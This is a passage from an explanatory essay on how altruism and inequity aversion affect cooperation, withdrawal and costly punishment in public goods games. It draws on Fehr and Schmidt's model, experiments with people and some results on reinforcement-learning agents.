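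Which effect is larger depends on how quickly the cost of a gift rises with its size. Nakao's formulas give the smallest discount factor, the weight on the next round relative to the current one, that can sustain the most efficient gifts. If a gift of x costs x², selfish players need a discount factor of 0.50, and players who put a tenth of their total weight on each other's payoffs need 0.47, so altruism helps slightly. If it costs x⁴, selfish players need only 0.25 and the altruists need 0.36, so altruism makes the gifts harder to sustain. Small gifts then cost almost nothing, so the altruists keep giving nearly half of the efficient amount after a betrayal, compared with a ninth of it when the cost is x².

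*Socially Optimal Altruism in a Game of Sequential Punishment* (Povey, 2020) finds a similar pattern when people move one at a time. In its parable, islanders finish their beers in turn and either walk to the bin or throw the bottle into a neighbor's garden. Anyone who litters can expect those who finish later to throw bottles into their garden. More altruistic islanders are less tempted to litter but also less willing to punish offenders this way. The island generally stays clean only if altruism is in a middle range, high enough to limit temptation and low enough to keep the threat of punishment credible.

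Some arguments suggest that altruism could strengthen deterrence. Hwang and Bowles concede that an altruist who punishes to change a free-rider's behavior might punish more than a selfish player, because the altruist also values what everyone else would gain. They consider this unrealistic because people seem to punish largely out of anger. *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered* describes an altruist who does something undesirable now so that others can't exploit it later. *Altruism and Strategic Courage* finds that more altruistic Samaritans are less likely to show strategic courage, the firmness that Buchanan thought they needed to stay out of the Samaritan's dilemma.

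The order of moves also matters. According to the "rotten kid theorem," even a selfish child will serve the family's interest if an altruistic parent acts last, because what the parent gives the child depends on how the whole family has done. In the Samaritan's dilemma, however, the altruist's problem is that she acts last. *Samaritan vs Rotten Kid* (Dijkstra 2002) reconciles the two results. An altruist who moves last can get her best outcome if and only if the selfish players cannot manipulate the "price" of their own payoffs, roughly how much she must give up to make them better off. An altruist who moves first can get it if and only if each selfish player's action affects, at the margin, only that player's own payoff. Free-riding in a public goods game fails this second condition because withholding a contribution also lowers the other players' payoffs.

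A learning agent also has to acquire foresight through training. An altruistic learner could discover the benefit of withholding only if the selfish learner responds soon enough for the altruist's algorithm to connect later rewards to the earlier withholding. A selfish learner may need thousands of episodes to change its behavior.

### When the other player gains by cooperating

In some games, a player does worse by defecting against a cooperator. In a Stag Hunt, two players each choose between hunting a stag, which requires both of them, and foraging alone. Suppose each gets 4 if both hunt and 1 if both forage, and if only one hunts, the hunter gets 0 and the forager gets 3. In the terms used earlier, this game has fear but no greed. Hunting is the best reply to a hunter, since it yields 4 instead of 3, but a player who expects the other to forage will forage too. A selfish player hunts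 only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to hunt.

If one player has an altruism weight of 0.5, hunting alone is worth 0 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 to it, the same as foraging together (1 + 0.5 × 1). With any larger weight, it hunts whatever the other player does. A selfish partner that learns this will hunt too, and the altruist gets 4 instead of risking a payoff of 1. The altruist cooperates as unconditionally as in the public goods game, and the partner learns this in the same way, but here both end up better off.

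In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) prove that every two-player game of this type has such a threshold. Below it, altruism still widens the range of starting beliefs from which the pair ends up hunting. They then trained pairs of learning agents in which neither, one or both agents were "prosocial," meaning they gave their partner's reward the same weight as their own (w = 1).

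In the simplest game, hunting together gave a reward of 2, foraging gave 1 whatever the partner did, and the researchers varied the penalty for hunting alone. Making one agent prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial. It did not guarantee success, because in this game only an agent with no concern for its own reward reaches the threshold for that. If the reward for hunting alone is −1, for example, a selfish agent hunts only if it thinks the probability that its partner will hunt is at least two thirds, and a prosocial agent still needs that probability to be at least one third.

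Larger groups were harder to influence. Among five agents on a star-shaped network, making only the central agent prosocial greatly raised the chance that all five would hunt. When every agent played with every other, a single prosocial agent had little effect. In a "weak-link" game, where the lowest effort among the five sets everyone's reward, coordination stayed poor even when all five were prosocial.

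Peysakhovich and Lerer also built two-player games on a five-by-five grid. In one, which they call Harvest although it is not the commons game of that name, a young plant gives 1 point to the agent that picks it and a mature plant gives 2 points to both agents. One prosocial agent improved results in this game. Agents playing at random often pick mature plants, and an agent whose partner waits can easily learn to wait too. In their grid version of the Stag Hunt, one prosocial agent helped little. The stag chases whichever agent is closer, so an untrained agent usually meets it alone, gets hurt and learns to avoid it before discovering that hunting together is rewarded. For one prosocial agent to help, its partner therefore has to both gain by cooperating and come across that gain while exploring.

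The authors do not extend their result to games in which defecting against a cooperator earns a higher payoff than cooperating. They warn that a partner may exploit a prosocial agent in a social dilemma, and that an agent does better by playing selfishly if its partner does not adapt enough to learn to hunt.

In games that fall between the Stag Hunt and the linear game, one player's effort changes how much effort suits the other. In *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?* (1994; journal version 1998), Bester and Güth examine whether altruists would earn more than selfish players in such games. Each player acts rationally on its own preferences, and evolution favors whichever preference brings the higher material payoff. They find that the answer depends on whether more effort by one player makes more effort worthwhile for the other (strategic complements) or less (strategic substitutes).

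A small example with complements shows how altruism can pay. Let each of two players get

payoff = own effort × (1 + other's effort − own effort)

Two selfish players each choose an effort of 1 and get a payoff of 1. If one of them has an altruism weight of 0.5, it works harder, which makes it worthwhile for its selfish partner to work harder too. The altruist settles at an effort of 1.4 and its partner at 1.2. The altruist's material payoff is then 1.12, more than the 1 it would have earned by being selfish, while its partner gets 1.44. But if the partner can't tell that it is facing an altruist and keeps its effort at 1, the altruist chooses 1.25 and gets only about 0.94.

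Altruism benefits the altruist here only because the other player can see it and respond. Possajennikov, in *On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences*, finds in a related model that only selfish preferences are evolutionarily stable when players can't see each other's preferences. A selfish learner that trains for a long time with the same altruist doesn't need to be told that its partner is altruistic, since it adapts to what the altruist does. A learner that meets a new partner every round has much less to adapt to. In the linear public goods game, even perfect information doesn't help the altruist, because a selfish player does best by contributing nothing, whoever the other players are.

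### People who contribute every round

In older experiments on how people respond to unconditional cooperation, the cooperator fared badly. These experiments used the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. *Suckers or Saviors?* (Weber and Murnighan, 2008) reviews several of them. In a 1960 experiment by Solomon, participants were puzzled by unconditional cooperators and exploited them. The result of a 1965 experiment by Lave fits the three premises almost exactly. Unconditional cooperation drew out cooperation at first, but participants who realized that nothing would provoke the other player tended to switch to steady defection.

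Weber and Murnighan suspected that larger groups work differently, and looked for "consistent contributors," people who contribute in every round whatever others do. They first reanalyzed a public goods experiment in which groups of four played six rounds. In each round, a player could keep $0.60 or spend it to give every member, including themselves, $0.40. By the formula above, an altruist contributes in this game if w is at least 1/6. Of the 35 groups, 9 had at least one consistent contributor. Their groupmates contributed in an average of 1.96 of the last four rounds, compared with 1.34 for members of the other groups. Consistent contributors earned $7.45 and their groupmates $8.08, while members of groups without a consistent contributor earned $5.93.

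In a second data set, with ten rounds, the marginal return was either 0.30 or 0.75, so the altruism threshold was 0.78 or 0.11, respectively. Consistent contributors made up 9 percent of players at the low return and 33 percent at the high one. They again earned more than members of groups without a consistent contributor, although at the low return their presence did not affect how much others gave.

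These comparisons can't show who influenced whom, since a person may keep contributing because the rest of the group is cooperative. Weber and Murnighan therefore ran two 20-round experiments in which some groups included a confederate who contributed in every round. In the first, the other members contributed in 9.5 of the last 16 rounds, compared with 7.0 in the control groups. In the second, the figures were about 11 and 4.

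Both differences probably overstate the effect. Weber and Murnighan removed control groups that had a consistent or nearly consistent contributor, which left the less cooperative groups for comparison. With all control participants included, the reported averages imply that they contributed in about 8.3 of the 16 rounds in the first experiment and 8.9 in the second. The confederate's companions still contributed more, by roughly one round in the first experiment and two in the second.

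So people in these groups did not exploit the unconditional contributor, and may have followed their example to some extent. Weber and Murnighan attribute this to norms, because participants in the second experiment saw contributing as more appropriate when someone always did it. A selfish learner has no sense of what is appropriate, so it would contribute only if doing so raised its own reward, which it does not in these games.

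The experiments also don't show that consistent contributors are altruists, because nobody measured their motives. One student in a control group, who contributed in the first 18 rounds, explained afterward that he had been curious about how his choices would affect other people's. Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand measured generosity by letting people divide money with someone who had no say. People who gave more also cooperated more in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but only when self-interest could not sustain cooperation in the game.

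Altruists can earn more than they would if everyone defected, even when nobody follows their example. In the five-player game, a lone altruist earns half as much as under universal defection and two altruists earn the same amount, but four who subsidize one free-rider earn 20 each, twice as much as if they all defected.

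## Aversion to inequality leads contributors to withdraw

An altruist whose weight is above the threshold contributes no matter how many free-riders it meets. An inequity-averse agent may contribute everything in a group of contributors and nothing once one or two of them stop. Its choice depends on the share of free-riders in the group and on α and β.

Suppose an agent contributes alongside k free-riders who give nothing, while the other n − 1 − k players contribute as much as it does. The pot pays everyone the same, so any gap in payoffs equals the gap in contributions. If the agent holds back one unit:

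- Its own payoff rises by 1 − m.
- It falls less far behind each of the k free-riders, which raises its utility by α × k/(n − 1).
- It moves ahead of each of the other contributors, which lowers its utility by β × (n − 1 − k)/(n − 1).

The agent keeps contributing if its dislike of getting ahead of the other contributors outweighs the two gains, which rearranges to

k/(n − 1) < (m + β − 1)/(α + β)

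The left side is the share of free-riders among the other players, and the right side is the largest share the agent tolerates. Since α appears only in the denominator, the more an agent minds being behind, the smaller the share of free-riders it tolerates.

With five players, m = 0.5 and β = 0.8, the limit is 0.3/(α + 0.8). At α = 0 it is 0.375, so the agent tolerates one free-rider among the other four (a share of 0.25) but not two (0.5). At α = 1 it is about 0.17, so even one free-rider exceeds the limit. The table gives the agent's utility when each player contributes either all 10 units or nothing.

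| Free-riders among the other four | Contributing, α = 0 | Contributing, α = 1 | Refusing, either α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 25 | 22 |
| 1 | 20 | 17.5 | 19 |
| 2 | 15 | 10 | 16 |
| 3 | 10 | 2.5 | 13 |
| 4 | 5 | −5 | 10 |

An agent that refuses is never behind anyone, so α does not affect the last column.

The agent with α = 0 does not mind being behind, but it still withdraws when it meets two free-riders, because it contributes only to avoid being ahead of the other contributors. With one free-rider, there are three other contributors, and not getting ahead of them is worth 0.8 × 3/4 = 0.6 per unit, more than the 0.5 it costs to contribute that unit. With two free-riders, it is worth only 0.4.

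### When one free-rider ends all contribution

Fehr and Schmidt extend this reasoning to the whole group in their Proposition 4. They look for equilibria, meaning outcomes in which no player would do better by changing only its own contribution. The proposition has three parts:

- (a) A player with m + β < 1 contributes nothing, whatever the others do.
- (b) Let k be the number of such players. If k/(n − 1) is greater than m/2, the only equilibrium is the one in which nobody contributes.
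- (c) If k/(n − 1) is below (m + β − 1)/(α + β) for every remaining player, there are also equilibria in which those players all give the same positive amount.

Part (a) holds because contributing a unit returns m to the giver and reduces the giver's leads over others by an amount worth at most β. It applies to mildly inequity-averse players as well as selfish ones. For example, a player with α = 0.8 and β = 0.4, the weights used earlier to illustrate the formula, would free-ride at m = 0.5.

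The proof of part (b) considers the contributor who gives the least. At least k other players give nothing, so this player is behind them. Giving less would narrow those gaps but move the player further ahead of the other contributors. Fehr and Schmidt assume that α is at least β, so the benefit of catching up with each free-rider at least offsets the discomfort of moving ahead of one contributor. That leaves at most n − 1 − 2k contributors to discourage the cut, each by less than 1/(n − 1) per unit because β is below 1. If k/(n − 1) is at least m/2, their combined effect is less than the 1 − m that the player saves on each unit, so the player gives nothing. There can therefore be no lowest contributor, which means that nobody contributes.

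In the five-player game, m/2 is 0.25, which is also the share that one free-rider makes up. Fehr and Schmidt state part (b) for shares above m/2, but their proof also covers a share equal to m/2. So if every player minds being behind at least as much as being ahead, one free-rider ends all contribution, however large β is. The agent with α = 0 is an exception only because it violates this assumption. Under the condition derived at the start of this section, which does not need the assumption, an agent with β = 0.8 keeps contributing alongside one free-rider as long as α is below 0.4.

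The condition in part (c) depends on the share of free-riders, so larger groups can sustain contributions with more of them. With α = β = 0.8 and m still at 0.5, a group of 21 can do so with three free-riders. But the proposition establishes only that such equilibria exist. Everyone contributing nothing is always an equilibrium too, because a lone contributor loses money and falls behind everyone else.

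That makes cooperation fragile even where the condition holds. Suppose four agents with α = 0 are contributing alongside one free-rider, and one of the four stops, perhaps because its learning algorithm is trying a different action. The agent that stopped would do better to resume, since three others still contribute. But each of those three now faces two players who give nothing, and would do better to stop. Whether the group recovers depends on who adjusts first.

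### Whom withdrawal protects

In the five-player game with one free-rider, a contributor who withdraws alone earns 25 instead of 20, but only 10 if all four contributors withdraw. Agents with α = 1 withdraw one after another until none contributes, because each withdrawal earns the agent that makes it 5 more. The second to withdraw goes from 15 to 20, the third from 10 to 15 and the last from 5 to 10.

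When the contributors withdraw, the free-rider's earnings fall from 30 to 10, a loss of 20, while the four contributors lose 40 in total. An agent earns more by withdrawing only while the others keep contributing, and agents with the same aversion to inequality will withdraw too.

Withdrawal also lowers the contributors' own utility, from 17.5 each with one free-rider in the group to 10 each after everyone has withdrawn. They would prefer that everyone withdraw only if α were above 4. An altruist that meets a free-rider loses reward from the environment but not subjective reward. Here the subjective rewards themselves form a social dilemma, in which each contributor prefers to withdraw but all four would be better off if none did.

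Withdrawal could still help if it led the free-rider to contribute. Fehr and Schmidt show that this depends on the order of moves in a prisoner's dilemma between a selfish player and an inequity-averse one with m + β > 1. If both choose at the same time, both defect. If the selfish player moves first and the other sees its choice, the selfish player has a reason to cooperate, because the second player will match that choice. Fehr and Schmidt cite two experiments in which first movers cooperated much more often than people who chose simultaneously.

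In larger groups, a selfish player has a similar reason to contribute as long as the others are willing to match its contribution. If it gives 4 units instead of 10, agents with α = 1 will give no more than 4. If they also give 4, everyone earns 16. If the others always match it, the selfish player would earn 25 by giving everything and 10 by giving nothing.

After a collapse, the selfish player no longer has that incentive. If it starts contributing again alone, its payoff falls from 10 to 5, and each of the others still sees three players giving nothing. An agent with α = 1 contributes only if all four others do, and one with α = 0 only if at least three do. In a two-player game, an agent starts contributing again once its partner does.

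### How people respond when others give less

Fehr and Schmidt pooled twelve sets of results from public goods experiments without punishment, with groups of 4 to 16 people and marginal returns from 0.1 to 0.75. In the final round, 73 percent of the 1,042 subjects contributed nothing, and the share ranged from 54 to 89 percent across the sets.

Their model predicts even less giving. To check it against several games at once, they assume, based on offers in bargaining experiments, that 40 percent of people have β = 0.6 and the rest have 0.25 or less. At m = 0.5, only that 40 percent would ever contribute. In a group of four, one unwilling member is enough to stop the others, and the chance that all four are willing is 0.4⁴, or about 2.6 percent.

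But a model in which everyone is selfish also predicts that nobody contributes, so the pooled figure cannot show that inequity aversion caused the withdrawal. Someone who gives nothing in the last round may have stopped because others did, or may never have wanted to give. To tell which is true, an experimenter has to find out what that person would do if the others gave more.

Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, tested how the contributions of 44 students in Zurich depended on what others gave. The students played in groups of four, with 20 tokens each and a marginal return of 0.4. Each student first chose a contribution, then filled in a table with how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20. A random draw then picked one member of each group to contribute according to their table, while the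 other three contributed their first choice. Every entry could therefore cost real money, and because the game was played only once, nobody could gain by building a reputation.

A selfish player would contribute nothing whatever the others gave, and an unconditional altruist would always contribute the same positive amount. An agent sufficiently averse to being ahead would give more when the others gave more. Half of the 44 students did this, although only four matched the others' average exactly. Thirteen always contributed nothing. Six raised their contributions until the others' average reached about 10 tokens and then lowered them. Only one student gave a constant positive amount, of one token.

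*Conditional cooperation* (Thöni and Volk, 2018) pooled more than 7,000 observations from 17 replications and found the same pattern. Conditional cooperation was the most common behavior, free-riding was frequent, and giving a constant amount above the minimum was very rare. Unconditional altruism with a weight above the threshold therefore describes few people in this game.

Only 12 percent of entries by the conditional cooperators in Zurich were above what the others gave. Fischbacher and colleagues argue that this explains why contributions decline over repeated rounds, since people who always give a little less than the others lower one another's contributions. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, also attribute the decline to a preference for giving less than others.

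A single free-rider would cause contributions to decline even if everyone else matched the others perfectly. Suppose three members of a group of four give whatever the other members averaged in the previous round, and the fourth always gives nothing. If the three start at 20 tokens, they give 13.3 in the next round, then 8.9, then 5.9. Agents with Fehr and Schmidt's preferences would drop to zero at once, because one free-rider among three companions is a share of 1/3, which exceeds the limit of m/2, or 0.2 when the marginal return m is 0.4.

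### Is it inequity aversion that makes people match?

The Zurich table showed only averages, so it could not test one prediction of Fehr and Schmidt's formula. Cheung (2012), in *New Insights into Conditional Cooperation and Punishment from a Strategy Method Experiment*, derives this prediction for three players and m = 0.5. Someone with β above 0.5 should match the lower of the other two contributions. Such a person would give 4 if the others gave 4 each, but only 2 if they gave 2 and 6, although the average is the same.

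Cheung asked 123 subjects how much they would contribute for each possible pair of contributions by the other two group members. When the pair's average was the same, subjects gave less if the two contributions were further apart, as the formula predicts. However, conditional cooperators also gave less than the others when the others gave equal amounts, which the formula does not predict. In *Variance, norms and cooperative behavior in public goods games*, an experiment with 120 people, those who contributed at all gave 9.09 on average when the others' contributions did not vary, 7.32 when they varied moderately and 5.83 when they varied a lot.

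Some matching is unrelated to anyone's payoff. In *What drives conditional cooperation in public good games?*, Katuščák and Miklánek (2022) had 191 subjects fill in four contribution tables, each based on a different number. The researchers removed one possible motive at a time and measured how much more people gave for each extra token in that number.

| Number on which subjects based their contribution | Extra contribution per token |
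|---|---|
| Average that the groupmates had chosen to give | 0.495 |
| Average given by the groupmates, with amounts copied from people outside the group | 0.492 |
| Average given by the groupmates, with amounts drawn at random by a computer | 0.440 |
| Average of random numbers unrelated to anyone's contribution | 0.322 |

Copying the amounts from outsiders removes any reason to reciprocate groupmates' intentions, and it made almost no difference. Drawing the amounts at random also removes any human behavior to conform to, which accounts for about a tenth of the matching. In the last version, matching the number does not reduce inequality, so Katuščák and Miklánek attribute the drop in matching from 0.440 to 0.322, about a quarter of the total, to inequity aversion. The remaining two thirds must have another cause, most likely confusion about the game or a tendency to drift toward whatever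 number is on the screen.

The estimate for this remainder depends on the experiment's design. It was 59 percent when different people filled in the first and last tables, and 45 percent among those who clearly understood the instructions. But Katuščák and Miklánek also cite two studies in which people played against computers, so nobody else benefited from their contributions. About half still looked like conditional cooperators. The share of people who match others is therefore a poor estimate of the share who are inequity-averse.

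Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022), in *The sophistication of conditional cooperators*, doubt that confusion explains why about a quarter of their participants match others' contributions almost exactly. They added games in which a player earns the most by giving some of their 20 tokens. In one, giving 7 earns a player the most whatever the others do. If the other three give 3 each, a player who matches them earns less than they could and also leaves the others worse off. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a player with α = 1 would give only 4, because each further token would put them too far behind. In such cases, most of the strong matchers instead gave the amount that earned them the most. They matched the others only when doing so raised the group's earnings. Fallucchi and colleagues conclude that these people follow a norm of cooperation, which explains their choices better than confusion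 or inequity aversion does.

### Does a person's aversion in one game predict withdrawal in another?

If α and β describe stable preferences, measuring them in one game should help predict what the same person does in another. Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011) tested this in *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, in which 61 people each played four two-player games without learning the results between games.

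They measured α in an ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split £20 and the other can accept the split or leave both with nothing. The lowest offer a person would accept shows how much they mind being behind. To measure β, they had people choose between taking £20 and leaving the other player nothing, or having both players receive an equal payoff, whose size varied. The smaller the equal payoff a person would accept instead of the £20, the higher their β. The two weights were uncorrelated, and 23 of the 61 people had a β larger than their α, which violates an assumption behind part (b) of Proposition 4.

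In the public goods game, each player had £10 and the marginal return was 0.7, so the model predicts that anyone with β below 0.3 would contribute nothing. The model got the totals about right, since 20 people had a β that low and 17 people contributed nothing, but it did not identify who would give. Of the 20 with a low β, 13 contributed something, compared with 31 of the 41 with a higher β, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among those with a higher β, people with a larger α gave slightly less, as the model predicts, but this could also easily be due to chance.

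β predicted choices better in a sequential prisoner's dilemma, where the second player knew what the first had done. A second player who defected against a cooperator gained £3 and opened a gap of £10, so the model again predicted that only people with β above 0.3 would cooperate. Four of the 20 people with a low β did so, compared with 19 of the 41 with a higher one. β may have been more informative here because second players, unlike players in the public goods game, did not have to guess what the other player would do.

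Of the 61 second movers, 57 answered defection with defection, but only 23 answered cooperation with cooperation. Against a randomly chosen second mover, a first mover would have earned more on average by defecting (about £10.46) than by cooperating (about £9.64). People's readiness to withdraw gives a selfish first mover reason to cooperate only if enough of them also return cooperation.

The same person may also cooperate conditionally in one game and not in the next. *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation* (2022) reports an online experiment with eight sequential prisoner's dilemmas. Few second movers answered cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection in all eight. Second movers cooperated conditionally more often when defecting would have gained them less or cost the first mover more. Inequity aversion predicts both effects, because a second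 mover with weight β repays cooperation only if β × (own gain from defecting + the other's loss) is larger than the gain. A β of 0.4 is enough when defecting gains £3 and costs the other player £7, but not when it gains £5 and costs them £5.

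## Aversion to being behind leads contributors to punish

A contributor who dislikes being behind a free-rider can close the gap by giving less, but that also hurts everyone else who gave. When the public goods game includes Fehr and Schmidt's punishment stage, the contributor can instead pay to lower the free-rider's payoff. Lowering that payoff by one unit costs the contributor c, which is less than 1, so each unit of punishment narrows the gap by 1 − c.

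In a single round, a selfish player never pays to punish a free-rider, and neither does an altruist or an agent averse only to being ahead. The last of these has α = 0, so it does not mind that the free-rider earns more. The most it could gain by paying is a smaller lead over other players who are also paying to punish, and because β is below 1, it values that less than the money it would spend.

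### When the threat is credible

Fehr and Schmidt's Proposition 5 concerns a group in which n′ of the n players are "conditionally cooperative enforcers" and the rest are selfish. An enforcer has to meet two conditions. Its m + β must be at least 1, so that it is willing to contribute as long as everyone else does. It must also dislike being behind enough to pay for punishment:

c < α / [(n − 1)(1 + α) − (n′ − 1)(α + β)]

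To see where this limit comes from, suppose that one selfish player has given nothing, all the enforcers are punishing it, and one of them considers taking one unit less:

- It saves c.
- It falls further behind the free-rider by 1 − c, which lowers its utility by α(1 − c)/(n − 1).
- It gets ahead of each of the other n′ − 1 enforcers by c, which lowers its utility by β(n′ − 1)c/(n − 1).
- It falls less far behind the n − n′ − 1 contributors who are not punishing, which raises its utility by α(n − n′ − 1)c/(n − 1).

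The enforcer keeps punishing if the two losses outweigh the two gains, which rearranges to the condition above. The limit on c rises with α and with the number of enforcers.

If both conditions hold, there is an equilibrium in which everyone contributes the same amount, which can be the whole endowment. If a selfish player contributes less, each enforcer reduces that player's payoff by the shortfall divided by n′ − c. The free-rider then ends up with the same payoff as the enforcers, which is less than it would have earned by contributing.

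In the game without punishment, a high α destroyed cooperation because a contributor who was behind could only respond by giving less. When punishment is possible, players learn who gave what after contributions are final. An agent that dislikes being behind can't take its contribution back, but it can pay to reduce the free-rider's payoff. A selfish player who expects this contributes. Then nobody is behind, so the enforcers' high α doesn't reduce their utility.

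Everyone contributing nothing is still an equilibrium. Fehr and Schmidt think people would settle on full contribution, because no other outcome is both efficient and the same for everyone. That argument assumes players can think about the game before they play it. Agents that learn by trial and error may settle on contributing nothing.

### Enforcement in the five-player game

Suppose n = 5, m = 0.5 and c = 0.2, and that four agents have weights α = 1 and β = 0.8 while the fifth player is selfish. Without punishment, the four agents stop contributing as soon as one player free-rides. With punishment, their threat is credible because c is below the limit of 1/2.6, or about 0.385. Each of the four takes 10/3.8, or about 2.63, from a free-rider who gives nothing. The free-rider loses about 10.5 in total and each punisher pays about 0.5, which leaves all five with about 19.5, whereas the selfish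 player would have earned 25 by contributing.

| What the four others do | Each of them gets | The selfish player gets | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidize the free-rider | 20 | 30 | 110 |
| Withdraw | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Punish the free-rider | 19.5 | 19.5 | 97 |
| Deter it, so that it contributes | 25 | 25 | 125 |

Compared with the subsidy, the group earns about 13 less in a round when the enforcers punish the free-rider and 15 more in a round when the threat works. Punishing once therefore benefits the group even if it makes the free-rider contribute for only one extra round.

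The fewer enforcers there are, the lower c must be for them to punish. With the same α and β, the limit on c is about 0.227 for three enforcers, 0.161 for two and 0.125 for one, so at c = 0.2 punishment requires at least three. A lone enforcer with α = 5 would also punish at c = 0.2, since the limit is then 0.208. If c were above 0.25, no lone enforcer in a group of five would punish, however much they disliked being behind.

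Even four enforcers with α = 1 may fail to punish. Suppose one of them expects the other three not to punish. Taking a unit from the free-rider would cost this enforcer 0.2, and narrowing the gap would be worth exactly 0.2. But falling behind the three contributors who kept their money would lower its utility by another 0.15, so it does nothing. By the same calculation, it punishes only if at least two others do. Agents with identical preferences can therefore all punish or all do nothing, depending on what each has learned to expect from the others.

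The selfish player gains 5 by refusing if nobody punishes it, so the threat has to be carried out nearly half the time to deter it. *Cooperation and Punishment under Uncertain Enforcement* (Sousa 2010) tested how reliable punishment has to be among people. In groups of four, players' decisions to punish took effect 100, 80 or 20 percent of the time. Punishment remained an effective deterrent at 80 percent but could not sustain high contributions at 20 percent, even though people punished low contributors more heavily in that version.

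### What happens when people can punish

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999), 112 students played ten rounds with punishment and ten without, in groups of four with 20 tokens each and a marginal return of 0.4. Some students stayed in the same group throughout, while others joined a new group every round, so they had almost no chance of benefiting later from punishing someone.

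| | Same group throughout | New group every round |
|---|---|---|
| Average contribution without punishment | 7.5 | 3.7 |
| Average contribution with punishment | 17.0 | 11.5 |
| Effect of punishment on earnings, first round | about −40% | about −40% |
| Effect of punishment on earnings, last round | about +20% | about +10% |

Among students in fixed groups, 82.5 percent contributed everything in the last round with punishment, while 53 percent of the same students contributed nothing in the last round without it. Punishment fell mainly on those who gave less than the others in their group, and they lost more the further below the others they were. In the fixed groups, 89 percent of these punishments led the punished student to give more in the next round.

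Fixed groups began to earn more with punishment than without it only in the fourth round, and changing groups only in the ninth. Free-riders, almost by design, did worse. Students who gave nothing in more than half of the rounds without punishment earned 16 percent less when others could punish them in the fixed groups, and 24 percent less in the changing ones.

When students who had started without punishment moved to rounds that allowed it, contributions rose at once, before anyone had seen a free-rider punished. Fehr and Gächter point out that this is hard to explain if people are selfish and learn only from past rewards. A selfish learner in the sense used here does learn only that way, so enforcers would have to punish it many times before it changed its behavior. The early losses could therefore be larger and last longer than they did among students.

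Fehr and Schmidt used the same experiment to check Proposition 5. They assume that 40 percent of people have β = 0.6. If these are also the people with an α of 1 or more, a random group of four has a 61 percent chance of containing enough enforcers to sustain cooperation. That figure depends heavily on α and β being correlated, but Blanco, Engelmann and Normann found no correlation between them. If the weights are independent, the chance under the same conditions is only about 24 percent. In the experiment, eight of the ten fixed groups came close to full cooperation, so either there are more enforcers than the model implies or people punish for other reasons as well.

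Ten rounds may be too few for punishment to benefit a group. Gächter, Renner and Sefton compared games of 10 and 50 rounds, played in groups of three, in which a player could punish someone by giving up one unit to take three from them. According to *The benefits of punishment* (2008), an account from their university, the option to punish was moderately harmful over 10 rounds and highly beneficial over 50. In the longer game, people contributed because they knew that others could punish them, and rarely had to be punished. Discover magazine reported that average earnings fell sharply in the last of the 50 rounds, when people tried free-riding or punished others without fear of the consequences.

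Engelmann and Nikiforakis (2012), in *In the long-run we are all dead*, replicated the benefit over 30 rounds and then let people hit back. Their 120 participants earned the following amounts per round in the second half of the game, when full cooperation would have earned them 32:

| Version of the game | Average earnings, rounds 16–30 |
|---|---|
| No punishment | 22.67 |
| One chance to punish per round | 27.69 |
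| Punishment and retaliation without limit | 24.34 |

The gain in the last version is small enough to be due to chance. Contributions were about as high as with one chance to punish, but feuds between some people used up the benefit. Kamei and Tabero (2025), in *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games*, also found no significant increase in contributions when people who were punished could retaliate. People who had punished low contributors lost about as much to retaliation as people who had punished others.

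Proposition 5 leaves this problem out because its enforcers act last. Even with a final stage for retaliation, a purely selfish player would not pay to strike back. Over many rounds, though, a selfish learner might discover that hurting its punishers makes them stop.

Even without feuds, the net effect of punishment varies widely. *Antisocial punishment across societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) covers public goods games with 16 participant pools around the world. In some pools, people punished high contributors as much as low ones. National Geographic's *Winners don't punish* reports that in 13 of the 16, average earnings were lower with punishment than without it. The largest test so far, *Integrative experiments identify how punishment affects welfare in public goods games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2026), varied 14 features of the game across 360 conditions, with 7,100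 participants. The effect of punishment ranged from a 43 percent gain in welfare to a 44 percent loss. So whether a group benefits from punishment depends mostly on the particular game, and a designer can't assume that the favorable results from Zurich will carry over.

### Inequality or retaliation

People will pay to punish free-riders, but these results don't show that they do it because they dislike being behind. A free-rider has earned more than the contributors and has also treated them badly, so someone who wants to reduce inequality and someone who wants to retaliate will both punish the free-rider.

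Some evidence suggests that people punish because they dislike inequality. Nicklisch and Wolff (2010) cite two studies, Dawes et al. (2007) and Johnson et al. (2009), that found egalitarian motives behind costly punishment. Cheung asked 123 subjects how much they would punish each of two other players for every possible pair of contributions by those players. Each unit a subject spent on punishment took three from the target. Subjects punished a player more if that player gave less, and also if the other player gave more.

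Fehr and Schmidt's formula predicts this second effect, although the third player has done nothing to the target or the punisher. If the punisher gave more than both of the others, paying to punish one of them leaves the punisher further behind the other, and is worthwhile only if the punisher's α is above 2. If the third player gave even more than the punisher, paying instead reduces the punisher's lead over that player, and with β = 0.6, an α above 0.7 is enough.

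But as Cheung notes, other models could also explain his results. The same low contribution may seem worse when others are generous, for example. Fehr and Gächter asked 33 students how angry they would be, on a scale from 1 to 7, at someone who gave 2 francs. The average was 5.7 when the students imagined that they and the other members had given between 14 and 18 francs, and 3.8 when they had given between 3 and 7. Both the gap in earnings and the offense are larger in the first case, so the anger could come from aversion to being behind or from the offense itself.

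Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2005), in *Driving Forces Behind Informal Sanctions*, separated the two by making the gap impossible to close in one version of their experiment. Subjects played a three-person prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators earned 24 tokens each and a lone defector earned 44. In one version, each token a player gave up reduced a defector's earnings by 2.5 tokens. In the other, it reduced them by only one, so a cooperator who spent 8 tokens would end up with 16 against the defector's 36, still 20 behind. At c = 1, an inequity-averse player never punishes, whatever their α.

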